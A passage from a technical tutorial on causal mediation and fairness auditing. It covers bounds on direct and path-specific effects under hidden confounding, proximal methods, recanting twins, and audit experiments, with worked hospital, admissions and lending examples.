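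Wu and colleagues divided people in the Adult data into eight groups by age, education and marital status. By their rule, predictions were unfair in four groups, fair in one and undecidable in three. These results are for effects along all paths together, so they do not show how the method performs on a direct effect in real records. Selection into the Adult dataset is also a problem, because bounds do not correct for it.

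### Computing cost

The number of types grows very quickly. With the six Berkeley departments as the mediator, there are 36 ways for department to respond to sex and 4,096 ways for admission to respond to sex and department, which makes 147,456 types in total. *Sharp nonparametric bounds for decomposition effects with two binary mediators* (Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander, 2021) needed 16,384 types for two mediators in sequence. A third binary mediator would raise this to more than a billion.

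Subtracting the range for the direct effect from a known total effect gives sharp bounds for the indirect effect through both mediators together. But when the auditor splits the indirect effect further, adding or subtracting the separate ranges usually gives a wider range than necessary, so each combination needs its own calculation.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining types only for the variables that prevent identification. Graphs with several independent hidden causes pose a harder problem, because independence adds equations that multiply unknown frequencies together, which a linear program cannot handle. Ignoring the independence still gives an auditor valid bounds, but they may be much too wide.

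Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, gives an example in which a hidden cause affects A and M but does not directly affect Y, and A affects Y only through M. The total effect of A on Y lies between −0.08 and 0.12. If the auditor allows the same hidden cause to affect Y directly, the range becomes −0.48 to 0.52. An auditor who draws extra two-headed arrows to be safe can therefore lose most of the information the records provide about the effect.

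Bellot works out when a single linear program gives sharp bounds for graphs in which each district has at most two hidden causes. The Berkeley graph with M ↔ Y meets the conditions. Assumptions that rule out certain types, such as the one about missed appointments, keep the program linear. The accompanying Python package, partialid, reports whether the range it returns is sharp. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) instead presents a neural network trained once on simulated causal models to estimate bounds for new datasets without solving a new optimization problem each time.

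### Sampling models that fit the data

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) draw thousands of models that fit the data and look at how the effect varies among them, instead of solving for the two ends of the range. They give each hidden variable a limited number of values, which they prove is enough to represent any hidden cause when the recorded variables are categorical. Their algorithm repeatedly samples each person's hidden value, adjusts the equations to match the records and calculates the effect. It reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 people, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

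The researchers then analysed COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 as high. They built the graph with FCI and background knowledge. Their table of results, in percentage points, treats each protected attribute in turn:

| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or other) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age (over 30 or under) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
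| Sex (male or female) | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

(The direct effect here is the change if the program treated the group named first as the other group, so its sign is reversed.)

The graph has no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race had to be zero, whatever the scores were. The entire raw gap then counts as spurious, and the width of the range for the spurious effect reflects only the limited data. An auditor who added an arrow from race to prior convictions could get a very different result.

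The age result depends on whose effect the auditor measures. Among defendants over 30, treating them as younger would make a high score more likely by 3 to 45 points. But the direct effect of being older, averaged over all defendants with mediators held at the values they would have had if under 30, ranged from −0.4 to 9.8 points, where a positive value means a high score is more likely. Both results could be correct because the calculations use different people and different baselines.

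A 95% range from this method also depends on the method's starting assumptions, which determine how often it draws each of two models that the data cannot distinguish. In the coin-toss example, an auditor could not tell from any number of records whether the direct effect was 0 or 1, yet the algorithm could still return a range narrower than 0 to 1. Rho and colleagues note that an auditor can use the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the full bounds.

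### Continuous variables and the share of people harmed

The method of types needs variables with a limited number of values, so auditors often group continuous ones. Grouping the mediator can change which effect is measured. Rho and colleagues divided defendants into those with more than two prior convictions and those with two or fewer. If race raised someone's number of convictions from three to ten, their recorded mediator would stay the same, and the audit would treat any resulting change in the score as a direct effect.

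The indirect effect on a continuous outcome can be bounded if the outcome has known limits. If surgeons scored patients from 0 to 10 and the mediator changed for 10% of them, the indirect effect could be at most one point in either direction. Without such limits, a few patients' outcomes could change by any amount, so the range of possible effects could be infinite.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, handle continuous outcomes but answer a different question, which is how many people an effect along a path makes worse off. Suppose surgeons would refuse 30% of patients if they treated everyone as majority patients, and 40% if they treated everyone as minority patients, with attendance unchanged. The direct effect is ten percentage points. The share of patients who would lose their operation under the switch to minority treatment is at least 10%, but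 could be as high as 40% if the switch also gave operations to the 30% whom surgeons would otherwise have refused. Nobody sees both decisions for the same patient, so the exact share is unknown even without hidden causes.

For continuous outcomes, the method compares the two distributions at every threshold and uses the largest gaps to set the bounds. It does this separately for people with different recorded characteristics and then averages the results, which narrows the range. In simulations with 5,000 people and one recorded characteristic, the direct effect was beneficial on average but harmed 41% of people. The true bounds on that share were 22% and 45%.

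Yan and colleagues applied this to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that randomly offered families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The mediator was neighbourhood poverty, and the outcome was adults' psychological distress:

| Path | Estimated share harmed | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
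| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

Earlier studies had found that the vouchers improved adults' mental health on average. The new estimates suggest that many adults still did worse, although any increase in distress, however small, counts as doing worse. The direct and indirect figures also rely on the assumption that neighbourhood poverty and distress have no hidden common cause, and randomizing the voucher offers does not rule one out.

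### Sampling error around the bounds

The linear program treats the recorded percentages as exact. In an audit they come from a sample of people, so the ends of the range are estimates. A larger sample makes these estimates more precise, but it does not make the two ends converge to a single value.

Richardson and colleagues describe two ways to allow for sampling error. One interval contains the true effect with 95% confidence, and the other contains the entire range of possible effects with 95% confidence. Suppose the hospital's range is 0.20 to 0.40 and each end has a standard error of 0.03. The interval for the true effect extends each end by about 1.64 standard errors, to 0.15 and 0.45. The interval for the whole range uses 1.96 and runs from 0.14 to 0.46. These formulas assume that the estimated ends roughly follow a bell curve, which can fail, for example, when an end is the larger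 of two nearly equal expressions. An audit report should give the estimated bounds and the wider interval separately, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty more records would remove.

### When the bounds include zero

Bounds that include zero are not evidence of fairness. The hospital's range of −0.15 to 0.70, for example, is consistent with no direct effect and with a very large one. The auditor should not report the midpoint as a best guess either, because the records give no reason to prefer it to any other value in the range.

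The width of the range matters more than whether it includes zero. A range of −0.01 to 0.02 would show that any average direct effect was small, and well within an auditor's tolerance of 0.05. Even the hospital's wide range rules out surgeons directly favouring minority patients by more than 15 points. Gabriel and colleagues argue that wide bounds are worth publishing because they show how heavily a single estimate depends on its assumptions. Here, the mediation formula's figure of 0.29 looks precise only because the formula assumes there are no hidden common causes.

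If the range is too wide for a verdict, the auditor should record the finding as unresolved and then add assumptions one at a time, starting with the easiest to defend. The report should name the first assumption that makes the range exclude zero and give the evidence for it. For the hospital, the dispute then becomes whether as many as 10% of patients would miss an appointment only if they belonged to the majority. Staff and patients can discuss that question without understanding linear programs. If they cannot agree, neither the hospital nor its critics can claim that the audit settled whether there was discrimination.

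## Changing the effect or collecting more data

If the bounds are too wide for a verdict, the auditor can ask about a different effect or collect data that the institution's records lack. Changing the effect changes the question, so the auditor has to state the new one. Researchers designed several of the alternative effects for recorded intermediate confounders, variables that A affects and that in turn affect both M and Y, such as health at the first visit in the hospital example. These alternatives do not solve the problem of a hidden common cause of M and Y.

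### Holding the mediator fixed

The controlled direct effect suits policy questions, such as how much refusal rates would still differ between the two groups if the hospital got every patient to the appointment.

If M and Y share a hidden cause, records give only a range for this effect. Kaufman, Kaufman and colleagues (2005) used linear programming to find such bounds in *Improved Estimation of Controlled Direct Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. *Bounds on Direct Effect in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables* gives formulas for these bounds.

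In the hospital from the previous section, surgeons refused 30% of all minority patients after an attended appointment, and another 35% of minority patients missed the appointment. If those patients had attended, surgeons might have refused anywhere from none to all of them, so with full attendance the refusal rate would be between 30% and 65%. The same reasoning gives 10% to 35% for majority patients. The controlled direct effect is therefore between −5 and +55 percentage points. The range is 60 points wide because 35% of one group and 25% of the other missed the appointment. If hardly anyone had missed it, the range would be narrow no matter how strong the hidden cause was.

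This effect can mislead if the institution chooses the mediator value. Surgeons might treat the two groups alike after an attended appointment but excuse a missed one only for majority patients. A report on the effect at full attendance would then show no discrimination.

### Drawing the mediator at random

Randomised interventional effects replace each person's own mediator value with a random draw from a group. Let G(0) be a draw from the values that people with the same background characteristics would have had if A were 0, and G(1) a draw from their values if A were 1. Then

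interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, Zhang, Shan and Li (2026) apply these effects to race, perceived discrimination and life satisfaction. Their indirect effect measures how much satisfaction would change if perceived discrimination shifted from the distribution it would have if everyone were Black to the one it would have if everyone were white. They consider this more relevant to policy than the natural indirect effect, because a policy could change how much discrimination people face but not their race.

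With a recorded intermediate confounder L, and leaving out background characteristics, the average needed is

E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, l, m] × P(l | A = 1) × P(m | A = 0)

The random draw does not depend on the person's own L, so L never has to respond to two values of A at once. But the formula is correct only if the records include every common cause of M and Y.

Experiments on A and M would identify these effects despite a hidden cause, but the auditor may have wanted to measure something else. At each of the two universities with identical records, such experiments would give an interventional direct effect of 50 points and an indirect effect of zero. Both figures are correct, but they add up to only half of the 100-point total effect, and the auditor cannot use them to distinguish the two universities.

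Another problem is that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when nobody has an indirect effect, as Caleb Miles, who led the Nigerian HIV study, later showed. Suppose half of a hospital's patients come by bus and half drive. The hospital gives minority patients early appointments, so those who come by bus miss them, but surgeons overlook bus users' absences. Drivers always attend, though surgeons would refuse any who did not. Ethnicity therefore never causes a refusal through attendance.

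If attendance is drawn at random from minority patients, half of whom miss the appointment, then half of the drivers are assigned a missed appointment and surgeons refuse them. Those drivers are a quarter of all patients. If attendance is drawn from majority patients, who never miss, surgeons refuse nobody. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, and an auditor who took it for actual harm would blame the schedule for refusals that never happened.

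Drawing attendance separately for bus users and drivers would correct this. However, the usual definition allows that only for characteristics that A does not affect, and ethnicity may well affect who owns a car.

### Splitting the attribute into parts

An earlier section replaced A with one copy for each arrow so that ordinary software could check a path-specific effect. Separable effects treat these copies as real components that someone could change independently. At Berkeley, one component could be the sex shown on the application form, and the other could be everything about growing up as a woman that influences the choice of department. The separable direct effect is the effect of changing only the sex shown on the form.

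In principle, an experimenter could set the two components separately and observe the decisions. A hidden common cause of department and admission would then not matter, because the experimenter would observe the required combination directly instead of calculating it.

In ordinary records, the components always have the same value, so this advantage is lost. Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Recanting twins*, note that the components cannot be distinguished in the data, so their existence is part of the assumed model. The hidden cause also still prevents the calculation. In the setting of *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026), natural and separable effects are identical, so renaming one as the other does not help.

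Some attributes may not divide neatly. For example, an accent can influence both how an interviewer judges someone and which jobs that person applies for. *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis* finds that when a treatment affects the outcome only through an unrecorded variable, the usual direct effect is generally a lower bound on an approximate version of the separable direct effect.

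Perceived sex could be such a variable. Suppose a committee infers sex from first names and is right for 90% of men and 90% of women, with mistakes unrelated to department. It admits people it takes for women ten percentage points less often. Comparing actual men and women within departments would show a gap of only eight points, because 90% of the women and 10% of the men receive the worse treatment.

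### Recanting twins

In the hiring example, the number of children is a recanting witness if the auditor forbids its direct path to the decision but allows its path through the strength test. Iván Díaz proposed in 2023 that analysts replace one of the two conflicting values with a random draw from the witness's distribution. Vo and colleagues call this draw a recanting twin.

To measure the direct path from children to the decision, the analyst changes the number of children the employer considers from the number the applicant would have as a man to the number the same applicant would have as a woman. In both cases, the strength score depends on the number of children of a randomly drawn twin instead of the applicant's own number. The analyst therefore does not need to know how the applicant's two numbers are related.

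Only the applicant's own number of children changes. If the path affects nobody, the result is zero, which interventional effects do not guarantee. With two mediators, the total effect splits into one part for each of the four paths and a remainder due to intermediate confounding. Vo and colleagues provide a test of whether the remainder is zero. They say that if the test does not reject this, it may be appropriate to interpret the results as natural effects. In a small audit, however, the test could easily miss a real remainder.

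*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) examines how well the new effects match the natural ones. The two are equal if the outcome equation is linear and the witness and mediator do not interact. They have the same sign if each path affects everyone in the same direction.

When neither condition holds, the two kinds of effect often disagree. Le and colleagues simulated 320 combinations of settings for several types of data. With a continuous mediator, the two kinds of effect ranked the four paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings, depending on whether the witness and the outcome were binary or continuous. They had opposite signs in 8% to 28% of settings for the path from the witness straight to the outcome, and in 18% to 37% for the path through both the witness and the mediator.

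Disagreement over ranking became more common as the correlation between a person's two possible values of the witness became more negative. An auditor cannot learn that correlation from ordinary records, and the size of the remainder did not predict disagreement. Le and colleagues did not base their settings on a real case, so the percentages are not error rates for audits. For binary outcomes, they also give bounds on the gap between the two kinds of effect, and an auditor can calculate these bounds from the data.

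Without such a check, a recanting-twin effect is reasonable evidence that a path affects the outcome for at least one person, but poor evidence about which of two forbidden paths does more harm. Its usual formulas also assume independent background factors, which rules out a hidden common cause of M and Y (M ↔ Y).

| Effect | Question about the hospital | From records, if M and Y share a hidden cause | From an experiment |
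|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct | How far would refusal rates differ if everyone attended? | Only a range | Yes, by assigning attendance |
| Randomised interventional | What if minority patients as a group had the majority's pattern of attendance? | Not identified | Yes, by assigning attendance |
| Separable direct | What if surgeons saw a different ethnicity on the same patient's file? | Not identified | Yes, if the parts of A can change separately |
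| Recanting twin | Does one particular path affect refusals? | Not identified | In principle, if the parts of both A and the witness can change separately |

### When the hidden cause does not reach the outcome

Sometimes the hidden cause affects A and M but influences Y only through them, as in the earlier example of where a defendant's family settled. In *Identifying Direct Causal Effects Under Unmeasured Exposure-Mediator Confounding*, Boileau, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) prove that in this case the formula behind the +7.1 points at Berkeley still gives a valid average of controlled direct effects.

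They then call the result the natural direct effect for the whole population, which is harder to accept. As explained in an earlier section, when A and M share a hidden cause, the formula usually gives the average effect only for the group with A = 0.

Boileau and colleagues' first simulation could not have revealed the difference, because the direct effect was 3 for everyone and any weighted average of it would also be 3.

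Their application compared people who had one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine after an earlier infection with people who had two doses and no sign of infection. Infection history was the hidden cause, and antibody level was the mediator. The direct effect was a risk ratio of 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.74. This interval was too wide to show how much of the difference in protection came through antibodies.

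*Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* gives a similar result for studies of how long something takes to happen. If a hidden cause links the mediator only to a competing event, such as a death that rules out a later arrest, the analyst can still compute a redefined direct effect. Neither result helps if the hidden cause also affects the outcome of interest.

### Using proxies for the hidden cause

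Proximal methods can handle M ↔ Y if the records contain two imperfect measurements, or proxies, of the hidden cause. The mediator-side proxy may influence the mediator but is otherwise related to the outcome only through the hidden cause. The outcome-side proxy may influence the outcome but is related to the mediator and the other proxy only through the hidden cause. Both conditions must hold among people with the same recorded characteristics.

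Suppose frailty is the hidden cause of missed appointments and refusals of surgery. The mediator-side proxy is whether a patient booked hospital transport, which surgeons never see. The outcome-side proxy is a nurse's note of frailty, which surgeons read but which does not affect attendance. The records show the following for minority patients who attended:

| Transport | Share of attending patients | Nurse noted frailty | Surgeons refused |
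|---|---|---|---|
| Booked | 30% | 65% | 45% |
| Not booked | 70% | 35% | 15% |

The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Find one number for patients with a frailty note and another for patients without one, so that their average equals the refusal rate in both rows. This pair of numbers is the bridge function. Here the numbers are 0.8 and −0.2, since 0.65 × 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.45 and 0.35 × 0.8 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.15. They do not have to be probabilities.
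2. Average the bridge function over all minority patients, including those who missed the appointment. If the nurse noted frailty in half of them, the average is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 30%. This is the refusal rate if every minority patient had attended.
3. Repeat the calculation for missed appointments and for majority patients.
4. Weight the results by the attendance rates that the chosen effect requires. Using the majority's attendance for both groups gives the interventional direct effect.

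Surgeons refused only 24% of the minority patients who attended, because frail patients were more likely to stay away. To see why the method corrects for this, suppose half of all minority patients are frail, and surgeons refuse 60% of the frail patients who attend and none of the others. The nurse notes frailty in 80% of frail patients and 20% of the rest. The bridge function then averages 60% among frail patients and zero among the others, so it gives the right refusal rate for any mix of the two groups.

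The bridge function is unique here because patients who booked transport differ in frailty from those who did not. If they did not differ, the two rows would be the same and many pairs of numbers would fit. The general requirement, called completeness, is that the proxies vary enough to reflect all the relevant variation in the hidden cause. When the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden cause, so two yes-or-no proxies are not enough if frailty has three levels. The auditor cannot check how many levels frailty has, because it was not recorded.

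Weak proxies also magnify errors. The frailty notes in the table differ by 30 points between the rows. If they differed by only three points, a one-point error in the gap between refusal rates would change the difference between the two bridge numbers by a third.

Zhang and colleagues use this method for interventional effects when A itself affects the hidden cause, which is common in fairness audits. In simulations with 1,000 people, their main estimator had almost no bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 97% of the time. It stayed accurate when some of its statistical models were wrong, but the simulations did not test invalid proxies.

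### Two proximal methods for chosen paths

In the earlier hospital audit, health and refusal shared a hidden cause, and the effect through missed appointments alone could be computed only because the chart recorded health. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how to estimate such an effect when the recanting witness, in this case health, is missing from the data but two proxies for it are available. The method allows the witness and the outcome to share a hidden cause, but it assumes that no other hidden cause links the mediator and the outcome.

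Their simulations show why an auditor should not treat a proxy as if it were the missing variable. With 1,000 people, doing so produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time. The proximal intervals contained it 92% to 93% of the time, slightly below the intended 95%.

Wu, Bai and Cui then studied whether a college-preparatory track at US high schools raised later wages by improving test scores. The hidden witness was a set of traits such as self-discipline. One group of proxies covered lateness, absence and homework, and the other covered suspensions, fights and arrests. The path through test scores raised wages by $3.18 an hour (95% confidence interval $1.17 to $5.20) when measured from the college track, but lowered them by $3.47 an hour ($0.46 to $6.47) when measured from the general track.

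The researchers suggest that higher test scores may not be beneficial without the matching traits, but their proxies may be invalid. A suspension keeps a student out of school, so it may be related to absence directly and not only through self-discipline.

*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* allows a hidden cause to affect all four variables: A, the recanting witness, M and Y. One proxy is now on A's side instead of the mediator's, and the method needs three bridge functions. The first matches outcomes among people with A = 1. The second matches the first among people with A = 0, and the third matches the second among people with A = 1. Averaging the third over everyone gives the nested counterfactual. In simulations with 1,000 people, the main estimator's intervals contained the true value 95% to 97% of the time, provided at least one of four sets of bridge functions had the right form. The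 intervals of one simpler estimator contained it only 6% of the time when its bridge functions were wrong.

The application used 174,042 US birth records from Asian mothers living outside California. It examined whether adequate prenatal care prevents premature birth by reducing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication, excluding any effect through smoking. The estimated reduction in risk was 0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.03 to 0.07). Earlier analyses had suggested that care increased the risk through pre-eclampsia.

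The proxies were marital status and high blood pressure before pregnancy, and the second is a doubtful choice. The method requires that high blood pressure have no effect of its own on pre-eclampsia or prenatal care, yet it is a well-known risk factor for pre-eclampsia and a reason for doctors to see a patient more often. If each proxy has only two values, completeness also requires that the hidden cause have at most two, but the suspected hidden causes include income, housing, violence and racism, which together could take many more. The narrow interval does not account for any of this uncertainty.

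An auditor who proposes proxies should defend each missing arrow, just as they would for the original graph. For example, a hospital's staff could say whether surgeons ever see transport bookings.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

An experiment can avoid the hidden cause. In a correspondence experiment, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's with résumés, researchers vary a signal of the protected attribute, usually the name, on otherwise similar applications. In a vignette experiment, they give doctors or officials a written case and vary the person's stated ethnicity or sex. In both, researchers assign the signal at random, so it is unrelated to the rest of the application or case.

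An experiment that varies the perceived attribute isolates the part of the direct path that starts with the decision-maker's perception. As Weinberger pointed out for perceived race, it cannot measure an effect that passes through a mediator. A vignette could show that surgeons treat two patients with the same missed appointment differently, but not why minority patients miss more appointments.

The results also depend on what else the researchers put in the invented applications. An institution that cooperates with the audit can avoid this by copying real applications, changing only the sex on the form, and giving the copies to committee members who do not know which are altered.

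This design can distinguish the two universities that had identical records and identical results in experiments on sex and campus. Suppose an auditor relabels the men's applications as women's and leaves their addresses and campuses unchanged. Every man applied to the nearer campus. The university in Model 1 rejects women who do that, so it would reject all the relabelled applications. The university in Model 2 rejects only women who choose the farther campus, so it would admit them all. The auditor would get the correct direct effects, 100 points in Model 1 and zero in Model 2. The hidden cause does not bias these estimates because each file keeps the applicant's own combination of home and campus.

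Such experiments have other weaknesses:

- A name can suggest social class or age as well as ethnicity, so researchers should use several names and check what people infer from them.
- Doctors who guess the purpose of a study may answer more carefully than they would treat a patient.
- A correspondence experiment usually ends with a callback, so it does not cover discrimination at the interview or in setting pay.
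- Small gaps require many files. Detecting a rise in refusals from 30% to 35% takes roughly 1,400 vignettes of each version, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

### Querying an algorithm

An auditor with access to a program can measure the direct effect by changing the protected attribute and running the program again. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so the auditor has to run it several times with each value of the attribute and compare the averages.

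A program that does not use the protected attribute may still treat groups differently because it uses postcode or occupation. Changing those inputs shows how the program responds to them, but not how much the protected attribute affects a person's postcode or occupation.

If the invented lender's approval rates come from a program, an auditor can query it to find how occupation affects approval, but not how ethnicity affects occupation. Suppose the queries show that changing an applicant from salaried to self-employed lowers the chance of approval by 20 points in the north and 40 in the south. With 40% of minority applicants in the north and 60% in the south, the average is 32 points. Minority applicants are 25 points less likely to be salaried, so the indirect part is 25% × 32 = 8 points, as before. The 32-point average needs no assumption about hidden causes because it comes from the program,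 but the 25-point gap comes from the records. If 10 of those 25 points are due to a hidden cause associated with ethnicity, the effect of ethnicity through occupation is only 15% × 32 = 4.8 points.

Altered records must also make sense. If an auditor changes "female" to "male" but leaves maternity leave in the work history, the program processes a record that no real applicant would have, and the auditor may learn little from the output about real applicants. In a résumé, the auditor has to change pronouns and memberships in women's organizations as well as the name, and must decide whether each detail signals sex or is a qualification.

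Querying the program tests only its part of a decision. If a loan officer can overrule the program, the auditor also needs an experiment in which the officer sees the program's recommendation, as in normal work.
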